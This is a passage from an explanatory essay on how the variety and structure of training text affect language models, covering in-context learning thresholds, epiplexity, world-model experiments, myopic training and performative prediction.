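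Adding new contexts can split groups further, but it can never make it safe to merge states that the old contexts separated, as long as the old contexts keep some share of the mix. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that more varied text is a more complex environment, because it penalises a model for ignoring more differences. But variety also reduces the penalty for ignoring many of those differences. If new material makes up half the corpus and has no bearing on the two states above, the penalty for merging them is halved.

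The dilution becomes important if complexity has a price. Dalla Riva adds a charge of $\beta$ for every bit needed to specify the group. Splitting a group in two is then worthwhile when

$$\text{average gain in prediction} > \beta\, h(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the group's probability that goes to one of the two parts, and $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of the split, which is 1 bit for equal halves. At $\beta = 0.001$, a difference worth 0.0005 bits isn't worth keeping. If one context in 100 tested the difference, it would be worth 0.005 bits, and the split would be worth keeping. The condition resembles the one for Turner's jellyfish, with $\beta$ in place of the resources the sensor requires. Dalla Riva claims only that this quantity is a reasonable model of a preference for simplicity, not that training software minimises it.

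The theorem describes the best possible predictor but does not establish that training will find it. It also assumes that the model has direct access to the group that the state belongs to, whereas a real model has to infer the state from text. In the murder mystery, the theorem implies that a model that could tell the possible murderers apart would have a lower loss, but not that any particular model can do so.

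### Experiments on small models

Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The world states were languages, and the texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Some tests were calculations on the texts themselves. As the range of contexts widened, the number of groups that a perfect predictor had to distinguish grew from one to two, three and then five. The excess loss necessarily matched the formula exactly, because the formula is an identity.

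In other tests, models trained only on English, French and German did worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript. They also disagreed more with one another as the text became less familiar. The theory predicts this pattern, but almost any account of learning would too.

A more informative experiment used code in Lisp, a programming language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, often many words later. Dalla Riva varied the share of the training code that kept its brackets, then compared each model's loss on correct code with its loss on code whose brackets had been shuffled. The difference was close to zero (−0.002) for a model trained without brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept them, and 0.78 when all of it did. The training text never labelled any code as balanced or unbalanced. Keeping brackets in just a tenth of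 the code produced more than half of the full effect, so a modest share of relevant contexts was enough to make the model sensitive to a rule that spans long stretches of text.

Dalla Riva also let the training recipes evolve. Recipes were more likely to be copied, with small changes, if their models were better at telling correct code from shuffled code. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. This is selection between models in the sense described above, with a designed test instead of survival.

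All of this work used models far smaller than commercial ones, and Dalla Riva presents them as laboratory organisms for testing the theory. The hidden states were also easy to infer. The language of a text shows in almost every word, and brackets are visible characters, whereas a writer's intentions may leave only faint traces.

### How much complexity does text contain?

We can count the differences that matter when someone has listed the states in advance, but nobody can list them for the web. Measuring how unpredictable a text is doesn't solve this problem, because a file of random passwords is almost impossible to predict but contains nothing to learn.

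Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two, which they call epiplexity. It is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Their definition starts from the best short description of a dataset $X$. The description consists of a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the data, followed by the bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. Only programs that finish within a time limit $T$ are allowed:

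$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length in bits of the best program. The time-bounded entropy is the second term evaluated for that program, the part of the data that stays unpredictable.

They illustrate the difference with rows of cells, each either on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the loss never improved, and the data had high entropy but no epiplexity. Under rule 54, patterns move and interact in partly understandable ways. The loss kept falling slowly as training continued, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple to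 write down, so the difference comes entirely from what a limited learner can learn from the rows they produce.

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the estimate would be 3 million bits. Random data gives a flat curve and repetitive data gives a very brief drop, so the area is small in both cases.

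By these estimates, web text had more structure than records of chess games, which had more than a collection of small images. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was random detail, and structure was only a tiny fraction of the information in text too. Finzi and colleagues extended the comparison to a trillion tokens, using published formulas for how loss falls with model size and data, and language again had the most structure.

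Epiplexity fits the biological idea of complexity better than measures such as topic count or vocabulary size, because it leaves out variety that no response could track. It also depends on the learner, much as complexity in Turner's model depends on the animal's payoffs as well as its surroundings.

Epiplexity does not measure importance, though. An animal's payoffs distinguish a predator from a pebble, but epiplexity counts structure in web-page formatting the same way as structure in medicine. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. Models trained on that order later judged positions more accurately but were no better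 at chess puzzles. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a follow-up study, likewise found that a representation's predictability to an observer may not match its usefulness to a later learner.

### How text differs from an animal's surroundings

Some states of the world leave no trace in text. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether a stone on the sea floor, which no person has ever seen, is rough or smooth. An octopus could feel the difference, but every sentence is equally likely in both worlds. Dalla Riva calls such states linguistically equivalent and shows that no choice of training text can distinguish them. An animal with other senses may therefore face hidden conditions that a text predictor cannot. A larger group of differences could appear in text but is missing from a given corpus, and more varied text helps with these.

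A second difference is the consequence of failure. In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy contrasts the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. He writes that animals evolve among rivals in a dangerous world where "failing at any task means death". Most of a language model's training signal comes from imitating human text, with further pressure from task rewards and from what users like. Karpathy uses this contrast to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which language models notoriously got wrong without being eliminated for it.

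This contrast between animals and models is too strong. Many animal mistakes aren't fatal, and when Turner's jellyfish flees from nothing it only wastes energy. A lineage's growth rate is also an average, as a model's loss is. A lineage can recover from a year in which only one member in a thousand survived, just as a model can make up for losing 10 bits on one token by saving a hundredth of a bit on each of a thousand others.

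But a population can make up for its losses only if some animals survive. If one in a thousand does, a population of 500 has half a survivor on average, so it may well die out. The growth equation doesn't capture this because it lets a population shrink forever without reaching zero. Karpathy's point therefore holds for rare emergencies. A lineage that can't survive a condition that occurs once in a thousand generations will probably not last many thousands of generations. A model that fails at something equally rare has a slightly higher average loss, and its training continues. Pretraining covers far more kinds of situation than an animal ever meets, but it puts much less pressure on the model to handle each rare one correctly.

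Organisms and models also differ in what limits their use of cues. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* starts from the result that, if collecting information did not itself reduce fitness, having more of it could never lower an organism's expected fitness. The paper then accounts for that reduction and disputes that organisms should always collect information. In pretraining, the loss contains no term for memory or calculation, and the developer pays for the electricity. A model's capacity is limited, however, because the developer fixes the number of weights before training and everything the model learns has to fit into them. Another of Dalla Riva's results is that if no setting of the weights can distinguish all the states that the training contexts separate, the loss must stay above its minimum.

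Computing time is also limited, so a useful distinction can take too long to work out. In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells and had models predict the row four steps later. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the models had to consider every combination of hidden values.

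Developers can relax both limits by building larger models and training them for longer, which is much easier than giving an animal a bigger brain and the food to sustain it. A small model may have too little capacity to spare for a difference that matters once in a thousand contexts, while a larger model trained on the same text may have enough.

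## What does more varied text do to the model trained on it?

In Dridi and Lehmann's model, an animal can rely on innate responses while these cover the stimuli it encounters, and it benefits from learning once there are too many stimuli to store a response for each. Similarly, a language model can store an answer in its weights during pretraining or work it out from the prompt by in-context learning. If varied text affects a language model as a varied environment affects an animal, more variety should make the model rely less on stored answers and more on in-context learning.

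This is easier to test in models than in fruit flies, because an experimenter can set the variety to any level and train the same network again. The shift occurs in most of these experiments. Variety changes which solution a model learns, but it doesn't guarantee the most general one, and a general solution can disappear with further training.

### Stored labels and labels from the context

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test that used handwritten characters from many alphabets. Small transformers were given eight characters, each followed by its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by storing all the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had also appeared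 three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy its label from earlier in the sequence.

They then tested the two abilities separately. To test stored knowledge, they used a character the model had seen in training that didn't appear among the first eight. To test in-context learning, they used two characters the model had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random for that sequence, with four examples of each. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

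The more bursty sequences there were in training, the better the models learned from context and the worse they remembered labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. A similar mix of overall variety and short-term repetition favoured learning in Dridi and Lehmann's model.

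Most of these models were good at either remembering or learning from context, but not both. The exception was a model trained on data where some characters were much more common than others, with frequency inversely proportional to rank, roughly as it is for words. It remembered the labels of the ten most common characters and could still learn new characters from context.

Variety alone was not enough. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, never learned from context on the same data, even with the same number of weights. The task also differed from pretraining, since Chan and colleagues used images and scored only the last label in each sequence.

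### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) replaces characters with a problem whose best solution can be calculated exactly. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The model receives an input $x$, also eight numbers, and then a target $y$, which is the sum $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_8x_8$ plus random noise. It receives up to 16 pairs from the same task and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. The researchers draw $M$ tasks at random before training and train only on those, although the inputs and noise are always new. They then test the model on tasks outside that set.

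A model that knew the $M$ training tasks would do best on them by checking which ones fit the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{recall}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}}\; w^{(i)}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error that task $i$ would make on those examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The estimate is an average of the stored tasks, with most of the weight on those that fit well. A model meant for any task at all would do best with ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line to noisy data:

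$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

$X$ contains the inputs so far, one per row, $y$ contains their targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula.

The difference is easy to see with one number instead of eight. Suppose training included only two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The model has to predict the target for $x = 3$.

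| Examples in the prompt | True task | Recall | General rule | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=1.4$ | $w = 1$ (in training) | 3.00 | 3.36 | 3 |
| $x=1,\ y=2$ and $x=2,\ y=4$ | $w = 2$ (new) | 3.00 | 5.71 | 6 |

A model that relies on recall can identify a familiar task from a single noisy example. On a new task, it uses the most similar task from its training, and more examples don't help.

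Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks matched recall, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions moved towards the general rule. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training on more sequences from the same set of tasks. The extra training moved the model closer to recall when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and closer to the general rule when there were more than about 33,000.

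That second result is surprising because recall has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. A model that approaches the general rule has a somewhat higher training loss, but it can solve problems that were not in the training data. The researchers also checked whether the models just could not distinguish so many tasks. They compared the transformers with a blurred version of recall, which treats each stored task as a small range of possible tasks, and the transformers still did better on new tasks.

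The threshold depends on the model and the problem. It was only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks for a smaller transformer. Doubling the length of the lists roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible tasks grows much faster. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered it.

### Why variety favours the general rule

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain the effect by counting how many numbers a model has to estimate. In their artificial language, each document has one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. The words in a document are drawn at random according to its topic's probabilities.

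A reader who knows all the topics can work out which one a document has and predict from its list. A reader who knows none of them can count the words so far. If word $a$ has come up $C_a$ times among the first $t$ words, the best prediction for a new topic is

$$p(a) = \frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}$$

With four words in the vocabulary, a word that has come up three times in the first six gets a probability of 4/10.

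Learning $D$ topics over a vocabulary of $K$ words requires estimating about $DK$ numbers, while the counting rule belongs to a family with only $K^2$ adjustable numbers, however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is 16,384 numbers compared with 1,024. Each strategy becomes accurate only when there is enough text to estimate its numbers, so with many topics, a model can learn the counting rule from much less text than it needs to learn the topics.

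Small transformers followed the theory closely. In one comparison with a 64-word vocabulary, models trained on 32 topics used stored topics and did worse on documents with new topics than if they had given every word the same probability. Models trained on 8,192 topics used the counting rule on both old and new topics.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reach a similar answer by treating training as a contest between accuracy and simplicity. In a slightly simplified notation, the log odds that a model uses recall instead of the general rule are

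$$\eta = a\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is on the training tasks for recall than for the general rule, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex recall is. The constants $a$ and $\alpha$ depend on the network and the problem. Early in training, the complexity term is larger, so the general rule dominates. Adding tasks makes recall more complex, because it has to store them all, so the general rule dominates for longer. Dalla Riva's penalty for each distinction a model makes has a similar role.

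Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. After they fitted only three constants per setting, the equation predicted how transformers behaved on three kinds of problem, including under conditions not used for the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured preference was at least 0.98 in all three.

### Does the general rule last?

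Both explanations imply that recall catches up. In the equation above, the switch comes when

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{a\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, doubling the difference in complexity quadruples the training needed. Adding tasks delays the switch but prevents it only if the two strategies end up making nearly the same predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise conclude that the model must eventually stop using the general rule as the corpus grows, unless something limits the model's size or training. In their experiments, the loss on new topics fell at first and then rose steeply as the training corpus grew to the size at which the topics could be learned.

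This contradicts Raventós and colleagues, who found that training a small model for four times as long did not change the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that their own models drifted slowly towards recall even with a great many tasks.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) looks inside the networks and suggests how both could be right. It trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of tables that give the probability of one symbol following another. The general strategy is to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and check what came next. The network does this with an induction head, a pair of attention layers. The first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it, and the second uses those records to find the matches.

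Recall uses a different mechanism. The network averages information about neighbouring symbols into a summary that identifies the table, then predicts from a stored copy of that table. When the researchers inserted one sequence's summary while the network was processing another sequence, the network predicted from the wrong table.

They found two thresholds. The lower one, at about 94 tables, arises because two circuits compete during training. Whichever starts predicting well first receives more of the later adjustments, leaving too little for the other. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, and telling the network which table was in use, which speeds up recall, raised it tenfold.

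With more than 94 tables, the induction head forms first, but recall can still replace it later. Recall takes longer to do so as the number of tables approaches a second threshold, which Gibson and colleagues extrapolate to be about 7,000. By their formula, it takes about 12 times as long with 6,000 tables as with 3,500. Beyond the second threshold, the network apparently can't store the tables reliably, and it keeps the induction head permanently.

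The general rule may last either because the network lacks the capacity for recall or because training stops before recall replaces it. A bigger network then needs more variety to keep the general rule. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small model raised its variety threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks favoured recall more. An animal with more memory slots can likewise store more innate responses.

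Nobody can say where a commercial language model falls relative to these thresholds, because text isn't divided into countable tasks. The experiments with characters of unequal frequency suggest that there is no single answer, since a model may store its responses to very common kinds of text but work out its responses to rare ones from the prompt.

### Many tasks of the same kind

A large set of tasks has little variety if the tasks are nearly identical. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the same sort of regression problem with lists of ten numbers. Each list gives a direction in ten-dimensional space, and they trained models only on tasks whose directions were within a certain angle of a central one. At 15 degrees all the tasks are similar, and at 180 degrees they cover every direction.

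Below about 120 degrees, the models solved new tasks inside the training region but failed outside it. Above that, they solved tasks in every direction about equally well, including those opposite the centre. With noisy data the change came at about 135 degrees. Of a further 480 models, trained with between 4 and 2,048 tasks at different angles, some learned only their training tasks, some could also solve new tasks in the same region, and some could solve tasks anywhere. A model needed both enough tasks and enough spread to solve tasks anywhere.

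When the prompt contained only a few examples, the narrow models beat ordinary least squares, the usual general method, on tasks like those they were trained on.

Goddard and colleagues rightly emphasise that a model can master the whole space after seeing only part of it, but that part is large. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the region within 120 degrees of it contains about 94 percent of all directions. The result is better evidence that a model can fill a gap in its training data than that it can generalise far beyond it.

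### Complexity without language

If variety and structure matter more than subject matter, training on something other than text should also help a model. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tests this with rows of on-off cells like those in Finzi and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained a separate small language model, using the GPT-2 design, on each of a selection of rules for updating the cells. They then retrained only each model's input and output layers and tested it on pattern puzzles and on predicting moves from chess games between strong players.

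Models trained on rules with more complex behaviour learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately. Rules that settled into a uniform or repeating pattern gave worse results, and so did some of the most chaotic ones. The best results came from rules whose behaviour was complicated but still partly predictable, which is also the kind of behaviour with the highest epiplexity. Every rule determines the next row from the current row alone, but models trained on complex rules paid more attention to earlier rows, and the researchers suspect that this use of earlier rows is what transferred.

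"Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos" conjectures that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. Its experiment is too limited to support this, since the tests were narrow and each model was trained on just one cellular automaton rule. Such a model never has to work out which rule applies, so the study concerns the complexity of a source more than its variety.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated each training sequence with a different rule. The rule was a small neural network with random weights that determined how each cell in a 12-by-12 grid changed, and the model had to infer it from the earlier grids in the sequence. After 164 million tokens of this, they trained the same model on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Their models had 400 million to 3 billion weights, much larger than those in the other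 experiments.

The models that started on grids reached a given loss on text 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from scratch. Their final perplexity (the exponential of the log loss) was usually 4 to 6 percent lower. A 6 percent reduction is about 0.06 nats per token. Starting on grids was even better than starting on 1.6 billion tokens of additional text. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed, accuracy rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

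Several details suggest that the models had learned to infer rules. The benefit came mainly from the attention layers, which retrieve information from earlier in the sequence, since resetting them did the most damage. Models trained on grids had 22 times as many heads with the matching behaviour of induction heads as untrained models. Grids also helped more than nested brackets, which always follow the same grammar, although brackets differ from grids in other ways too.

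The useful amount of complexity depends on what the model has to do next. The least compressible grids worked best for web text, but grids of intermediate complexity worked best for code, which is more repetitive. Rules with only two cell states kept improving the model as training on grids continued, while rules with more states stopped helping.

### Learning the system behind the sequence

A model that solves new regression problems has learned a general method, but only for one kind of problem. Claims that language models understand the world usually concern a broader ability, having a world model, which is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or changes. A useful test from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) is whether a system has formed a compact description of its inputs and uses it to solve many problems, or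 has accumulated a separate trick for each one, as a calculator has. The paper considered it unproven that language models had formed and used such a description.

Board games are useful for studying this question because the true state of the game is known. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players capture and flip each other's discs. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, and about 5 percent of the time after training on about 140,000 games between strong players.

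The researchers then trained small networks to read the contents of each square from each model's internal activity. The best of these networks got 1.7 percent of squares wrong for the model trained on random games and 9.4 percent for the other model. When the researchers altered a model's activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

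Random games go through many positions that good players avoid, so they reveal more of the rules. But there were also more than a hundred times as many random games as games by good players, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast using taxi routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They trained transformers on directions that followed either the shortest path or a random walk. Both kinds of model almost always proposed a legal next turn. They also tested whether the models treated two partial routes as equivalent when both had reached the same corner and had the same destination. The model trained on random walks did so about half the time, and the one trained on shortest paths about a tenth.

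The difference affected how well the models handled detours. When 1 percent of turns were forced detours, the shortest-path model completed only about two thirds of its routes correctly, while the random-walk model's accuracy barely fell. Maps reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't exist. The random-walk model was again trained on far more data, and even it had no fully coherent map.

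Ordinary tests of prediction did not reveal the problem in either case. Many corners on a city grid allow the same turns, so a model can treat them as the same place and still get nearly every next turn right. Dalla Riva's theorem implies that the best possible predictor would distinguish these corners, but a model that doesn't can still come very close to the minimum loss, because the situations that expose the error are rare.

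A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by Vafa and another group of colleagues, shows that accurate prediction need not lead to the underlying law either. The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that matched its answers. Each sample of solar systems produced a different complicated and physically meaningless formula instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

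The data were varied, since every solar system was different. But the task was only to predict each planet's next position, and a model can do that by continuing the curve of the orbit. Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Training on varied data penalises a model for missing differences that affect the next observation, but doesn't require it to represent those differences in a form that would help with another question.

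Language models also remain sensitive to how common a piece of text is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The group later found a weaker form of the same tendency in o1, an OpenAI model that had extensive reinforcement learning to reason step by step.

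A model that can't decode reliably will be right more often if it leans towards sentences that people write, just as recall in the regression example is better at filtering out noise on a familiar task. This tendency lowers the average loss on ordinary text but causes errors on unusual text. More varied training text weakens the tendency only to the extent that it increases the share of unusual text.

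### Changing the objective instead of the data

Some researchers have concluded that the objective needs to change along with the data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trace the problem to the transformer's design. Attention can look up any earlier token, so the model never has to summarize the situation so far, whereas a recurrent network must because it carries only its summary forward.

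Their method adds a second task to next-token prediction. A small extra network is trained to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the actual next token. Training also adjusts the transformer to make this prediction possible. In the taxi example, the model's state after several turns, together with the next turn, should be enough to determine its state at the following corner without rereading the whole route.

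Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model performs both tasks perfectly, each internal state is a belief state, which contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this. Teoh and colleagues also report that their method did better than standard training on tests of world modelling, planning, reasoning and language. The extra network can also draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which made text generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

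The theorem doesn't by itself ensure a good map. A complete record of every turn would also count as a belief state, because it leaves nothing out, but a model with such a record could still represent the same corner as different places depending on the route taken to it. Any compression has to come from the fixed size of the internal state and the simplicity of the small network that predicts how it changes.

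## In what sense do a predictor's outputs have no consequences?

When a model in pretraining wrongly predicts "was" after "The ferry", the rest of the sentence doesn't change, though the prediction may have other effects. An output, or the computation behind it, could affect five different things. For each, there is also the question of credit, which is whether training adjusts the weights towards outputs or computations because of their later effects.

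| What might change | Is there an effect? | Does pretraining give credit for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | Yes | No |
| The next training text | No | There is nothing to credit |
| Later predictions in the same passage | Yes, through internal computation | Yes |
| The model's own input when people use it | Yes | No |
| The text in later training corpora | Yes, once someone publishes the output | No |

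### Effects during training

During training, every prediction affects the weights through the loss. If the next word is "dawn" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the adjustment pushes up its score nine times as hard as it would at a probability of 0.9. All later predictions come from the adjusted weights, so they depend slightly on this one. But the training software computes each adjustment only from the slope of the current loss, without checking whether a different prediction would have led to more useful weights later.

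The model's predictions don't affect which text it is trained on next. The philosopher Patrick Butlin notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that this is true whether the software draws passages at random or works through the corpus in order.

Within a passage, things are less simple. A transformer computes an internal state at each position, and later positions can look up the earlier states. The loss on "dawn" therefore also trains the computation that the model did at "ferry". If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full training signal is

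$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at one position for helping at a later one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much these terms matter. They distinguish two explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help the current prediction, because it will help a later one. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models with the $j > i$ terms removed.

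The first experiment used an artificial task that can hardly be done without pre-caching. The model receives a random number $x$ at each position. Usually it only has to return that number, but with probability $p$ it has to return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing the sine for the current number never helps with the current answer, and at $p = 0.01$ there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the next ten answers will depend on it. The ordinary model learned to compute it anyway. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

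The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't look up earlier positions got no lower than 5.33. The myopic model was better at the start of a passage but worse later, so normal training gives up a little accuracy early on for more accuracy later. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the difference grew with model size.

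Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Both their data and their method differed from those of Wu and colleagues, who still let later losses adjust the weights that turn an earlier state into a record for later positions to look up. Rofin and colleagues blocked this as well, so some of the larger gap may reflect badly organised records more than missing preparation.

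Rofin and colleagues also identify a third source of seemingly useless features. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position also gets computed at others, where it may not help. They measured all three sources in a transformer trained on Othello moves. For squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, the immediate prediction contributed nothing measurable to the model's representation of the square. Later predictions contributed a little, and weight sharing contributed more. This helps explain why such models represent the whole board but are less accurate on squares that don't currently matter.

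A model can prepare for later predictions without planning what to write. Rofin and colleagues found that, in Google's Gemma 2, the features with the most influence on later predictions, relative to the next one, were less useful than others for forecasting upcoming tokens. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for why later tokens can be read from a model's internal state. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial grammars computed mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths stored information about much later tokens.

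Pretraining can teach a model to do internal computation that only helps it predict later tokens. This computation has a kind of instrumental value, but the model's output doesn't. Teacher forcing discards each predicted token and feeds in the actual one, so a prediction can't change the text that follows.

### A choice with a second step

When people use a model to write, its outputs do affect its later inputs, because each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next. A model that chose tokens for what they let it write later would have an advantage, but as Butlin points out, a model has no chance to learn this during pretraining.

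Suppose there are two possible outputs, A and B. A scores 1 and leads to an input worth 0, while B scores 0 and leads to an input worth 3. Over both steps, A yields 1 and B yields 3.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates how much reward will follow each action. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new state. The table shows this for a learner that tries both options repeatedly, starts with every estimate at zero, moves each estimate halfway at every step and doesn't discount later rewards.

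| Tries of each option | Estimate for A | Estimate for the state after B | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.63 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.81 | 2.06 |

On the first try B looks worthless, because the learner doesn't yet know that it leads to a good state. By the third try, the learner has credited B with enough of the later reward to prefer it. The estimates eventually settle at 1 for A and 3 for B. A learner with a discount factor below one third would still choose A, because a reward of 3 one step later would be worth less than 1.

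Now take a predictor trained on records of people facing the same choice, 80 percent of whom picked A. If it gives A a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.8$, where it is 0.50 nats. The scores of 1, 0 and 3 don't appear in the formula. A predictor that gave B a probability of 0.9 because B is the better choice would have a loss of 1.86 nats. If people then used the trained predictor to make the choice, it would pick A four times out of five and score 1.4 on average, less than half of what was available. It would score higher if the people in the records had chosen better, but its own scores would never be used to correct it.

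### Influence that earns no credit

The remaining effect in the table is on later training corpora. People publish text that models wrote, and developers train new models on some of it, so models' outputs affect the inputs of later generations. Dalla Riva argues that the world language models learn about is partly of their own making, since their text enters new corpora and their code becomes infrastructure. Whether this effect gives a model any reason to produce outputs that make later text easier to predict depends on how the training handles it.

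Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the theory for this. They call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts, as when a bank predicts that a borrower will default, charges more interest because of this, and so makes default more likely. If a model with weights $\theta$ leads to data distributed as $D(\theta)$, there are two different things that training could aim for:

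$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, when those data are held fixed. An optimal model has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is also taken into account. In the second formula, the loss is averaged over data that depend on $\theta$, as in reinforcement learning.

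The example is a biased coin. A visible feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the results are as follows:

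| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads at $x = 1$ | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any model was in use | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

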